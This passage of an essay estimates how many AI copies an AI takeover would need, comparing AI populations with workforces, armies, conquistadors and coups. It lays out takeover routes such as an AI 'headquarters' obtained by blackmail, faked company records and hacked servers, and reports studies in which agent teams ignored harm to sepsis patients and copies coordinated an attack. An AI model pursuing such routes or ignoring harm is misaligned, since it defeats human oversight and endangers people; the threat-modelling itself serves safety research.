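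Those numbers are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence about experiments, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

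Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each has contributed half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally to software progress, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress two to three times through labour alone would therefore take four to nine times the labour.

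Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the increase has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, although people are not very good at judging their own speed. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives an initial figure of about three.

Increasing the labour of all 10,000 employees of the frontier laboratories tenfold would take the equivalent of 90,000 more people who never got in each other's way. If parallel work has its own λ of 0.5, it would take nearly a million more people working at human speed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up however many people it hired.

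Tadepalli objects that the calculation overstates AI's contribution. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips, because they can use each chip to test better ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that does not rule out an effect from experiment compute. Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and data on how the company actually allocated its chips would be better evidence.

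Either way, the episode shows that the two thresholds are different. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic noticeably, perhaps a great deal, and people still run the company. But the speed-up brings more capable systems sooner, which would shorten any period of protection.

### Counting an agent as a researcher

These calculations treat AI labour as if it came in whole researchers. OpenAI's figures show how far that is from what agents do now. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish the jobs that researchers give them without any human help:

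| Time the job would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which jobs agents are good at and changing what they hand over.

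An agent that succeeds at 46% of its tasks does not necessarily do 46% of a researcher's work. Suppose a team gives agents 100 jobs that would each take a person three hours. The agents finish 46, and people do the other 54 from scratch, which takes 162 hours. If someone also spends 15 minutes (an invented figure) checking each result, that adds 25 hours. The team has then spent 187 hours on work that would otherwise have taken 300, so it gets through these jobs 1.6 times as fast. Half-finished jobs may also save people some effort. This estimate covers only the work that people chose to delegate, and adding more agents would not improve it unless they succeeded at jobs where the first ones failed.

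Running time is a worse guide. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, though eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. By October, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI.

An estimate based on spending is even less plausible. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At Milkweed's rate of about $6 for an hour of expert work, that equals 400 hours of work a day, or 50 extra researchers for every human one, which OpenAI would surely have noticed.

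A survey in the November report suggests a much smaller number. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each remaining person does 1.67 times as much work. Using Greenblatt's formula, the compute trade gives a multiple of 1.34. By these estimates, agents add the equivalent of one-third to two-thirds of a researcher per human researcher, while Cotra infers nine for Anthropic.

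The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of working without any. They may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, the gap between the factor of 50 based on prices and the factor of 1.67 based on respondents' answers is too large to be noise. Diminishing returns explain some of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from treating every hour of research as the same kind of work.

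*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem by treating research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which only humans can do. The model leaves out experiments, so it describes only how AI thinking replaces human thinking. As AI improves, a given amount of compute supplies more research work, and the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Running more copies, much like greater efficiency, helps with the tasks AI can already do but doesn't shrink the human-only share. If that share takes a quarter of a project's time and the tasks must be done in sequence, even unlimited AI labour can make the project at most four times as fast.

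At OpenAI, humans made most of the decisions in the work they shared with agents. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, according to the September report, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs over the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Another 10,000 agents of that kind would still depend on humans for instructions.

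But this is changing quickly. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

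## Comparisons with workforces, armies and small groups that seized power

About 10,000 people build the most advanced AI, and overpowering everyone else on Earth seems to require far more. People who estimate how many AI copies a takeover would need usually start from a human group whose size they know, such as a company, an army or a country's workforce. Others start from small bands that conquered empires, and get numbers a million times lower. Either comparison is useful only if the human group can do something that a takeover would require.

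### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimates that a developer could run several hundred million AI copies with the same amount of computation it used for training. The copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and American military personnel, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. They would also equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion (65% of 7.9 billion people).

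The human figures in these comparisons have changed little since 2022, but estimates of the AI population have changed much more. Google's parent company has about 190,000 employees, Intel has fewer than 100,000, and the American armed forces have about 2.1 million members. If OpenAI's AI population is 7 million human-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate, rather than 300 million copies, the AIs would outnumber Google's staff by 37 to one and the American military by about three to one, and would equal 0.14% of the working-age population. If it is 20,000, Greenblatt's estimate, the AIs would be about a tenth the size of Google's workforce.

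Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with human-like skills work together to overthrow humanity. He calls the initial population of 300 million "just a starting point" and doesn't claim that it could defeat everyone on its first day. These AIs might have the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, so they could earn a lot of money and rent more chips, perhaps enough for billions of copies. Some could meanwhile improve the software so that each chip ran more copies. Eventually, the AIs might have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. They would then win as a large country beats a small one, through greater numbers and more resources, without having to be cleverer than humans.

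The argument depends much more on growth than on the three comparisons. Three hundred million AI copies would equal about 6% of the working-age population, and a side that small usually loses to everyone else. Intel and Google are relevant mainly because their employees design chips, run data centres and write software, which are the skills that would make an AI population grow. An AI workforce 37 times the size of Google's could therefore matter a great deal, even though it would be tiny compared with the human population.

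### Bodies, weapons and human defenders

Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people could switch the AIs off. If everyone could see that the AIs were attacking, people could shut down or bomb the relatively few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a site where they could run servers and build equipment without interference.

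He suggests several ways AIs could get a headquarters. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, so the site would officially belong to humans. They could find security holes in a company's systems and fake its records, so that managers thought the AIs were working for the company when they were working for themselves. If AIs already flew a country's military drones, they might defend a piece of territory, or offer their services to a government in return for protection. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, other governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

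He worries less about the AIs' lack of bodies, because they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and research new weapons. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That would be alarming, but it's a better argument about damage than about control, because nobody has ever governed a country over the internet without people on the ground. The AIs would need human followers or machines to hold what they took, and the 300 million doesn't include them.

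Human defenders would hope to have AIs on their side too. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would fail if AIs had goals in common and joined forces against people. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, asked why they would join forces. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that it seemed reasonably likely if companies developed them all in very similar ways. The reader also objected to his discussion of warning signs, which compared an AI takeover with civil wars, where people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. The reader pointed out that the sides in a civil war want different things, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people should find it easier to unite, but conceded that humanity has a poor record of uniting against global problems.

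*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this would be dangerous too, because anyone with a lot of computing power could create a lot of AIs. He describes the situation, in a phrase borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and have them rent more servers under cover of a trading firm. This would be harder in the chip market of 2026 than the essay suggests, since the AIs would have to outbid paying customers for most of what they rented. The essay's thresholds still range from a single AI to billions, depending on whether the number is for starting a takeover or finishing it.

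### Workforces and armies

Walmart, the largest private employer in the world, has about 2.1 million staff, about as many as the American armed forces, yet nobody considers it a takeover threat. Its employees are good at moving and selling goods, but they depend on suppliers, banks, courts and police, and couldn't keep operating if these turned against them. The armed forces have weapons, bases, secure communications and practice in acting together under attack. Two million human-equivalents could resemble either group, so their number alone isn't enough to judge whether they pose a credible threat.

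Even for armies, headcount is a poor guide to destructive power. An American ballistic missile submarine has a crew of about 150 and carries enough nuclear warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A very small number of AIs could threaten the world if they controlled such weapons, while 2 million AIs with no weapons and no way to get any would be more like a large office workforce than an army.

Lasting control takes more people than destruction does. A common rule of thumb in military planning is that suppressing an insurgency takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 8.2 billion people, that would be 164 million, roughly half of Karnofsky's starting population. All the world's armed forces together have only 20 to 30 million active members. Military analysts dispute the rule, and it assumes an occupier who must put people on the streets. A ruler who takes over a working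 police force needs far fewer of his own, and AIs might replace many patrols with cameras and drones. Still, the rule suggests why someone who pictures takeover as military occupation would put N\* in the hundreds of millions.

The largest groups to compare AI copies with are whole workforces. About 135 million Americans work full time, and the world's workforce is around 3.7 billion. A takeover does not require AIs to replace all these workers, because conquerors have generally let farmers keep working and taxed them.

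National workforces are more useful as a measure of economic power. Without robots, AI could match only the workers who can do their jobs on a computer. Economists estimate that a little over a third of American jobs could be done entirely from home. If the same share applies to full-time jobs, that is about 50 million of 135 million. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could support between 5.4 million and 180 million human-equivalents, depending on how tokens are converted to human work. If AI were able to do all the remote jobs, these chips might already provide enough capacity to match all the remote work in the United States, or only about a tenth of it.

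### How many workers could keep the chips running without people?

AIs that killed everyone in a takeover would have to replace the human workforce. In January 2026 Cotra proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, the AIs would need robots to repair power plants and data centres. Later, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the machines that do all this. If they killed everyone before they could do all of this, they would not survive either.

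AI Impacts, a research group, considers what this would mean for a plan to kill everyone. According to its essay, AI chips last five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could learn to run chip factories before it acted, but people would notice that much more easily than a hidden intention. It could also try to win over the people who already have the skills, but they live all over the world and it would need nearly all of them.

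Human extinction therefore requires AIs to be self-sufficient, but not every takeover does. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly keep firm control of the world while depending on people for physical work. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects in this way.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra roughly estimates that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, most of which she thinks could be robots. She asked whether only thousands might have to be human. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, said no and suggested tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, such as someone at the mine in Chile, or someone to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the building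 to connect a cable.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population running, and Lee agreed. She said she didn't know the real number. She wants somebody to map the whole production process, including how many people, machines and power plants it uses, and then track how many humans could disappear without affecting the AIs.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because their control software is poor, and that better AI would make good use of the bodies factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, and break too often. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, which is in the range Cotra describes, assuming none wear out. If each robot spent nine days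 in repair for every day at work, the AIs would need ten times as many. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

Ten million robots would also need a digital workforce. If each robot worked around the clock and took the full attention of one AI, operating them all would take 30 million human-equivalents, since each robot would need three human shifts a day. More AIs would have to design, plan and manage. On this rough calculation, self-sufficiency would take more AI labour than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI, but the world's chips might be able to supply it. The conversion from tokens to human labour is unreliable here, because the number of tokens a model needs for a software task is a poor guide to the number it would need for physical work such as repairing a pump.

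Byrnes argues that a much smaller group could eventually sustain itself without humans. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving a single AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search nearby houses for chips and solar panels, and each chip and panel they find can run another copy. They also build more robots, probably rather bad ones, from car parts and other salvage. The AIs would have hundreds of millions of chips to find, many of them in data centres. When they needed new ones, they could make them with electron beams, a method too slow for commercial factories but much simpler than the one those factories use. They could make up for the slow speed by filling enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines.

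A critic objected that the power grid would fail within days, then accepted that solar panels avoid this problem. The speed of growth seems a more serious problem. Growing from two robots to 10 million takes about 22 doublings, which would take five and a half years at three months per doubling, or 22 years at a year per doubling. If chips last for decades, as Byrnes believes, the slower population would have time to get a chip factory running, but if they last five to seven years, its salvaged chips would fail long before then.

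Byrnes recognises that his story also depends on AIs needing little computing power, and writes that it would basically fail if each robot took 10,000 high-end chips to control. His figure of two robots, the smallest of these numbers, therefore depends on the same uncertain conversion between computing power and AI copies as the rest. It is also only a starting number, because the two robots would have to become an industrial workforce before they could replace one.

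AIs that kept some people alive would have an easier task. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a society through willing people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything. Cotra and Lee therefore think it is important to know how many humans an AI would need. Cotra points out that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were threatened or glad to help could be enough.

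### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues that a group could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He cites three cases from the sixteenth century in which small European forces conquered much larger opponents within a few years.

| Commander | European force | Local allies | Other conditions | Result |
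|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Captured the emperor; many cities resented Aztec rule; smallpox | Took the Aztec capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Some Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Captured the emperor; civil war; plague | Took the Inca capital, with full control by 1572 |
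| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Local rulers' rivals | Better ships and armour; reinforcements from Portugal | Took strategic ports, not whole empires |

Kokotajlo believes technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. Steel, horses and guns gave the Spanish an advantage in Mexico and Peru, but Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home. He attributes the rest of the Europeans' success to strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned through practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

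AIs would have no such practice. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which may be right for superhuman AI but doesn't help the human-level AIs in the scarcity argument. Other parts of the comparison favor the AIs more. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting each other. Cortés, for example, had to beat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. The conquerors also won largely by persuading local people to fight for them. In Kokotajlo's version of an AI takeover, the war might be between one group of humans and another that has AI advisers, and the advisers end up in charge.

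Cortés started the conquest of Mexico with the famous 500 men, but only about one in 100 soldiers in the army that finished it was Spanish. A threshold for winning outright should therefore count the whole army. A threshold based only on the Spanish needs an account of where the AIs would find allies like the Tlaxcalans, whose city sheltered Cortés and led the uprising against the Aztecs.

Absolute numbers also mislead because the conquered empires were so much smaller than today's world. If the Aztec empire had 5 million people, Cortés landed with one man for every 10,000 of them. The same ratio for today's 8.2 billion people would be 820,000. Pizarro's 168 men against an empire of perhaps 10 million would scale to about 140,000. Cortés's allies at the final assault would scale to between 130 million and 330 million, about the size of Karnofsky's starting population. This arithmetic is very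 crude, and there is no obvious reason for power to scale with population. But anyone using the conquests as a yardstick has to choose between the number and the ratio, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than 800.

### Did these cases get chosen because they succeeded?

Three victories can show that such a conquest is possible, but not how often it works. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and replies that three such successful conquerors from one corner of Europe, within a few decades, can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. He also says that he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began writing, predicted a third case, and then found Afonso.

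The clustering is good evidence against pure luck, but the claim about failures is wrong. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto followed in 1539 with about 600. He died on the expedition, and roughly half his men got out, having conquered nothing. Afonso also failed to capture Aden, which controls the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan.

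Disease is another common objection. Smallpox and other European diseases eventually killed most of the population of the Americas, and the epidemic in Peru helped to cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In comments on his essay, Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. He accepts that disease helped the conquistadors by spreading chaos. Even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of the Aztec empire's strength, Cortés's 500 men would still have faced an empire of several hundred thousand, so disease can't fully explain the conquest. But a society that has lost nine people in ten may also lose its government, its army's chain of command and its harvest, which would leave it far weaker than a healthy society of the same size.

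Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They do show that a small force can win. But to set a threshold, we would need to know how often forces of each size succeed and under what conditions, and we can't learn that from three successes.

### Coups

A coup can begin with even fewer people. In Liberia in 1980, Master Sergeant Samuel Doe and 16 other soldiers stormed the presidential mansion, killed the president and took over a country of about 2 million. But in Spain in 1981, about 200 civil guards held the parliament at gunpoint, and their coup collapsed within a day after the king condemned it on television. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, who together commanded millions of people, but it failed in three days because important units would not attack.

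The largest of these forces lost, while the smallest won. Coup plotters seldom have to fight everyone else, because most soldiers and officials want to be on the winning side. The plotters try to make it look as if they have already won, and if enough people believe them, they do win. The 17 men in Liberia relied on thousands of others to accept the result. Political scientists who have catalogued coup attempts since 1950 find that about half succeeded, so these victories are not flukes. But most of the plotters were already in the armed forces or the government, and soldiers could imagine obeying them, whereas AIs would probably need a human to front the attempt.

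AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is an interview about a report that Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, on how a few people could use AI to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to help. AIs that could do their work would remove that safeguard. The report focuses on leaders who make AI systems loyal only to themselves, secret loyalties built into systems that other people use, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

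*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* cites Glasswing as a real example of exclusive access. Glasswing was Anthropic's programme to give important organisations a chance to defend themselves before it released a model with strong hacking abilities. The programme was meant to reduce danger, but it also let a few private actors decide who could prepare. The essay calls AI-enabled coups underexplored and Forethought's account the most comprehensive so far.

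The "small group" in this work is a group of people, who can be few because AIs do the work of everyone else, so the work isn't evidence for a low N\*. Replacing an army and a civil service might take millions of AIs, while a few hundred might be enough to replace only the few dozen officers and technicians most likely to refuse. The number depends on how many people would still cooperate, so counting chips or plotters isn't enough to determine it.

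### What the comparisons leave out

None of these writers derives a threshold from a model of takeover. Karnofsky compares population sizes, Kokotajlo describes three conquests, and the Forethought work explains how AI could remove an obstacle. A model would have to list the steps the AIs must take, from staying hidden to defeating resistance and holding on to power. It would also have to estimate the labour each step takes against a given human response, and the chance that the whole plan works. N\* would be the smallest population for which that chance was high enough to make the threat credible.

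The self-sufficiency threshold comes closest, because someone could in principle calculate it by mapping the supply chain. Cotra chose to forecast it partly for this reason. She considered asking when AIs could take over the world if they worked together, but found that question much more confusing because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. However, the answer to her clearer question applies to AIs that want to survive without us, and AIs could rule the world long before they could do so.

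In order of size, the yardsticks run from one to several billion.

| Order of magnitude | Group | What the group does or did | Why it is not a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karnofsky's escaped AI; Byrnes's lone AI with two robots | Starts to grow | Growth could fail, or people could stop it |
| 10 | 17 soldiers in Liberia | Seized a government from inside the army | Thousands of others accepted the result |
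| 100 | Pizarro's 168 men; Cortés's first 500 | Began the conquest of an empire | Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico, and civil war weakened Peru |
| 1,000 | Afonso's usual force | Captured ports | Did not conquer whole empires |
| 10,000 | Employees of the frontier AI laboratories | Build the most advanced AI | Research is not control |
| 100,000 | Google's staff; Cortés's allied army | Run computer services for billions of people; took the Aztec capital | Google has no army, and the Aztecs had no modern state |
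| 1 million | Walmart's staff; the American armed forces | Sell goods; fight wars | The same headcount gives very different powers |
| 10 million | The world's armed forces; the people who sustain today's AIs, as Cotra and Lee guess | Defend every country; keep chips and power running | AIs could rule while people did the physical work |
| 100 million | The American full-time workforce; Karnofsky's starting population | Runs a large economy; could earn money and expand | Conquerors need not replace the workers they rule |
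| 1 billion | The world's workforce | Runs the whole economy | Matching all of humanity is more than many routes to power would take |

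## Why equal headcounts need not mean equal danger

The human-equivalent measures only an amount of work. Two AI populations with the same number of human-equivalents can differ in how quickly they finish a plan, which parts of it they can manage, and how well they work together. One of them may also be able to do something that no number of ordinary people could. Comparisons of AIs with Walmart's staff or Cortés's army leave out these differences, because they assume that N human-equivalents would be about as dangerous as N people.

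### Speed

An AI copy that works 50 times as fast as a person counts as 50 human-equivalents, and so do 50 copies working at human speed. The two are equally useful only if the work can be split evenly among the copies. A plan might take one person 100 days, with 20 days spent on steps that each depend on the one before and 80 on work that any number of copies could share. Fifty copies at human speed would need 20 days for the dependent steps and 1.6 for the rest, or 21.6 days. One copy at 50 times human speed would finish the whole plan in two days.

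Speed helps less when the work has to wait on outside events. If 10 of the 20 days in the chain are spent waiting for a delivery or a laboratory result, the fast copy needs 11.8 days, which makes it less than twice as fast as the slow one instead of about eleven times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power to judge how much speed matters in AI research. The normal company has about 4,000 staff and a year to work. The slow company has 800 staff and one week, and none of its researchers is better than the median at a leading AI company. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company would match the slow one's entire output within a tenth of its year. The automated company has 200,000 AIs, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast.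 Greenblatt argues that if the slow company does so much worse than the normal one, the automated company should do better by at least as much. He expects it to progress at least 10 times as fast as the normal company, and probably about 20 times.

Speed contributes far more to this estimate than the number of workers does. To allow for crowding, Greenblatt and Lifland treat 50 times as many workers as only about three times as useful. They also consider the objection that research may depend on a balance of inputs, much as a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop but one with a hundred times the water gains little. They doubt that AI research depends on such a narrow balance, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. But that growth was in computing power, and nobody has ever made researchers 50 times faster, so the figure of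 20 is still a well-argued guess.

In a conflict, speed would matter most when people have to notice something and decide how to respond. The factor of 50 already includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so in any given hour the AIs work at most about 17 times as fast as a person. At that speed, they would do more than three working weeks of human planning in an eight-hour night. GPT-6 Astra is much slower. It generates 33 tokens a second, which is about four times the speed of human thought.

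Speed and headcount can move in opposite directions. In Dean's chip example, making each copy 30 times faster cut total output to about a fifteenth. N would also fall to about a fifteenth, even though the AIs might be harder to stop.

### Uneven skill

A single value of N also hides the AIs' weak points, because w depends on the task. Imagine an AI population that would equal 10 million people if it spent all its tokens on software, but only 10,000 if it spent them all on managing human accomplices. If a plan is 90% software and 10% managing accomplices, measured in human working time, then

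N = 1 / (0.9/10,000,000 + 0.1/10,000) ≈ 99,000

An ordinary average would have given 9 million. The true figure is much lower because the AIs spend about 99% of their tokens on the tenth of the work they are bad at. If they can't do that tenth at all, N for the whole plan is zero, unless they find people to do it for them.

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay about inference scaling argued that "human-equivalents" is a fair measure mainly when an AI's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's. In AI research, for example, a model might be very good at running many experiments but poor at the long, connected thinking that leads to new concepts. Greenblatt replied that his estimate of 20,000 covered only AIs at least as good as top human experts at everything. Such an AI can replace a person in any job, so the estimate works as a minimum even though the number of people each AI is worth varies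 by field.

The commenter replied that by the time a system is 10% better than experts at conceptual work, it might be 1,000% better at fast, parallel work. Greenblatt agreed this was possible. He also accepted that the measure may not make sense for earlier AIs, and that those AIs could plausibly be very important to the risk.

That concession matters because the AIs of 2026 are of the earlier kind. According to figures reported by EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents are about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring a training run as at writing the code that serves a model. For such AIs, a count based on average skill is too high if a plan needs something they do badly, and too low if the whole plan depends on what they do best.

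### Coordination and shared errors

Copies of one model can share what they learn in a way that people can't. Once a developer has trained one copy to do something new, it can load the same change into every other copy, while a company with 200,000 employees has to teach each of them. The copies may also have the same aims, in which case they would avoid the kind of fighting that broke out between Cortés and other Spaniards.

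Copies also share mistakes. If three people independently review a plan and each has a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If copies would miss it for the same reason, because of something in their shared weights, the chance stays at 10% however many of them review the plan. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this problem in research, where AIs could each match any individual human and still do worse than a human group because they think too much alike. Their estimate assumes that someone has solved it. Shared errors would also help people trying to stop a takeover, since a trick that fools one copy may fool them all.

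Good behaviour in a single copy may not carry over to a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same Anthropic model. The study tested five models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. In the basic version, the manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the agents could not message each other.

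One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each comes to an average of $1,445 a patient.

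More capable models did not reliably form safer or less safe teams. When Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, worked in teams, its programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than when it worked as a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. The ranking was different on a second job, a news recommender that had to trade accuracy against views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

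Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Single agents led teams by an average of 24 points across the models, but by only 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

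Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to put one coder in charge of the system's safety, with permission to change anybody's code.

None of this is evidence that copies would conspire. The agents had no hostile aims, and the harm came from coders doing only their own part. A conspiracy might have the same problem, because somebody has to check that the parts of a takeover plan fit together. But the conspirators could appoint a leader.

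The results are more worrying for what they suggest about copies outside the plot. If agents tend to ignore harm outside their own task, a few hostile copies could work among thousands of obedient ones that notice something wrong and do nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that situation, and all the models they tested came from one company.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs, and an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that safety research looks mainly at individual models, while social influence in a population of agents may override what each would do alone. If so, copies could end up acting together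 without starting with a common aim.

### Work that no number of ordinary people could do

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow the speed of an initially smooth flow to grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

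In clock time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At the speed of human thought, producing that many would take about 2,200 working years. If the agents had needed as many tokens to do a day of human work as GPT-5 does on software tasks, their output would equal only 65 to 650 working years.

None of these figures reflects why the result was remarkable. Ordinary workers would not have solved the problem in a year, whether there were 440 of them or 440,000. Converting tokens into human workdays is meaningless for a job that those humans would never finish.

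OpenAI's researchers steered the effort. They moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related question about the Euler equations (which describe a fluid with no viscosity), and used the coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. An Anthropic employee and a mathematician at New York University had already solved another version of the Euler question. OpenAI says nobody there saw their work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Since a few human experts were already working on similar problems, the agents' advantage may have been speed and numbers as much as insight.

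The Euler solution took far fewer agents than the Navier–Stokes solution. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or at most two and a half working years of clock time. That is less than a hundredth of the work that went into Navier–Stokes, yet the result surprised OpenAI's own researchers.

Mathematics suits large groups of agents because a computer can check a finished proof, so it doesn't matter if thousands of attempts fail. But failed attempts at a takeover would alert people. AIs are also becoming very capable in more dangerous fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) showed that both models, with their safeguards off, could break into a well-defended simulated company network.

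### Could a few very able AIs be enough?

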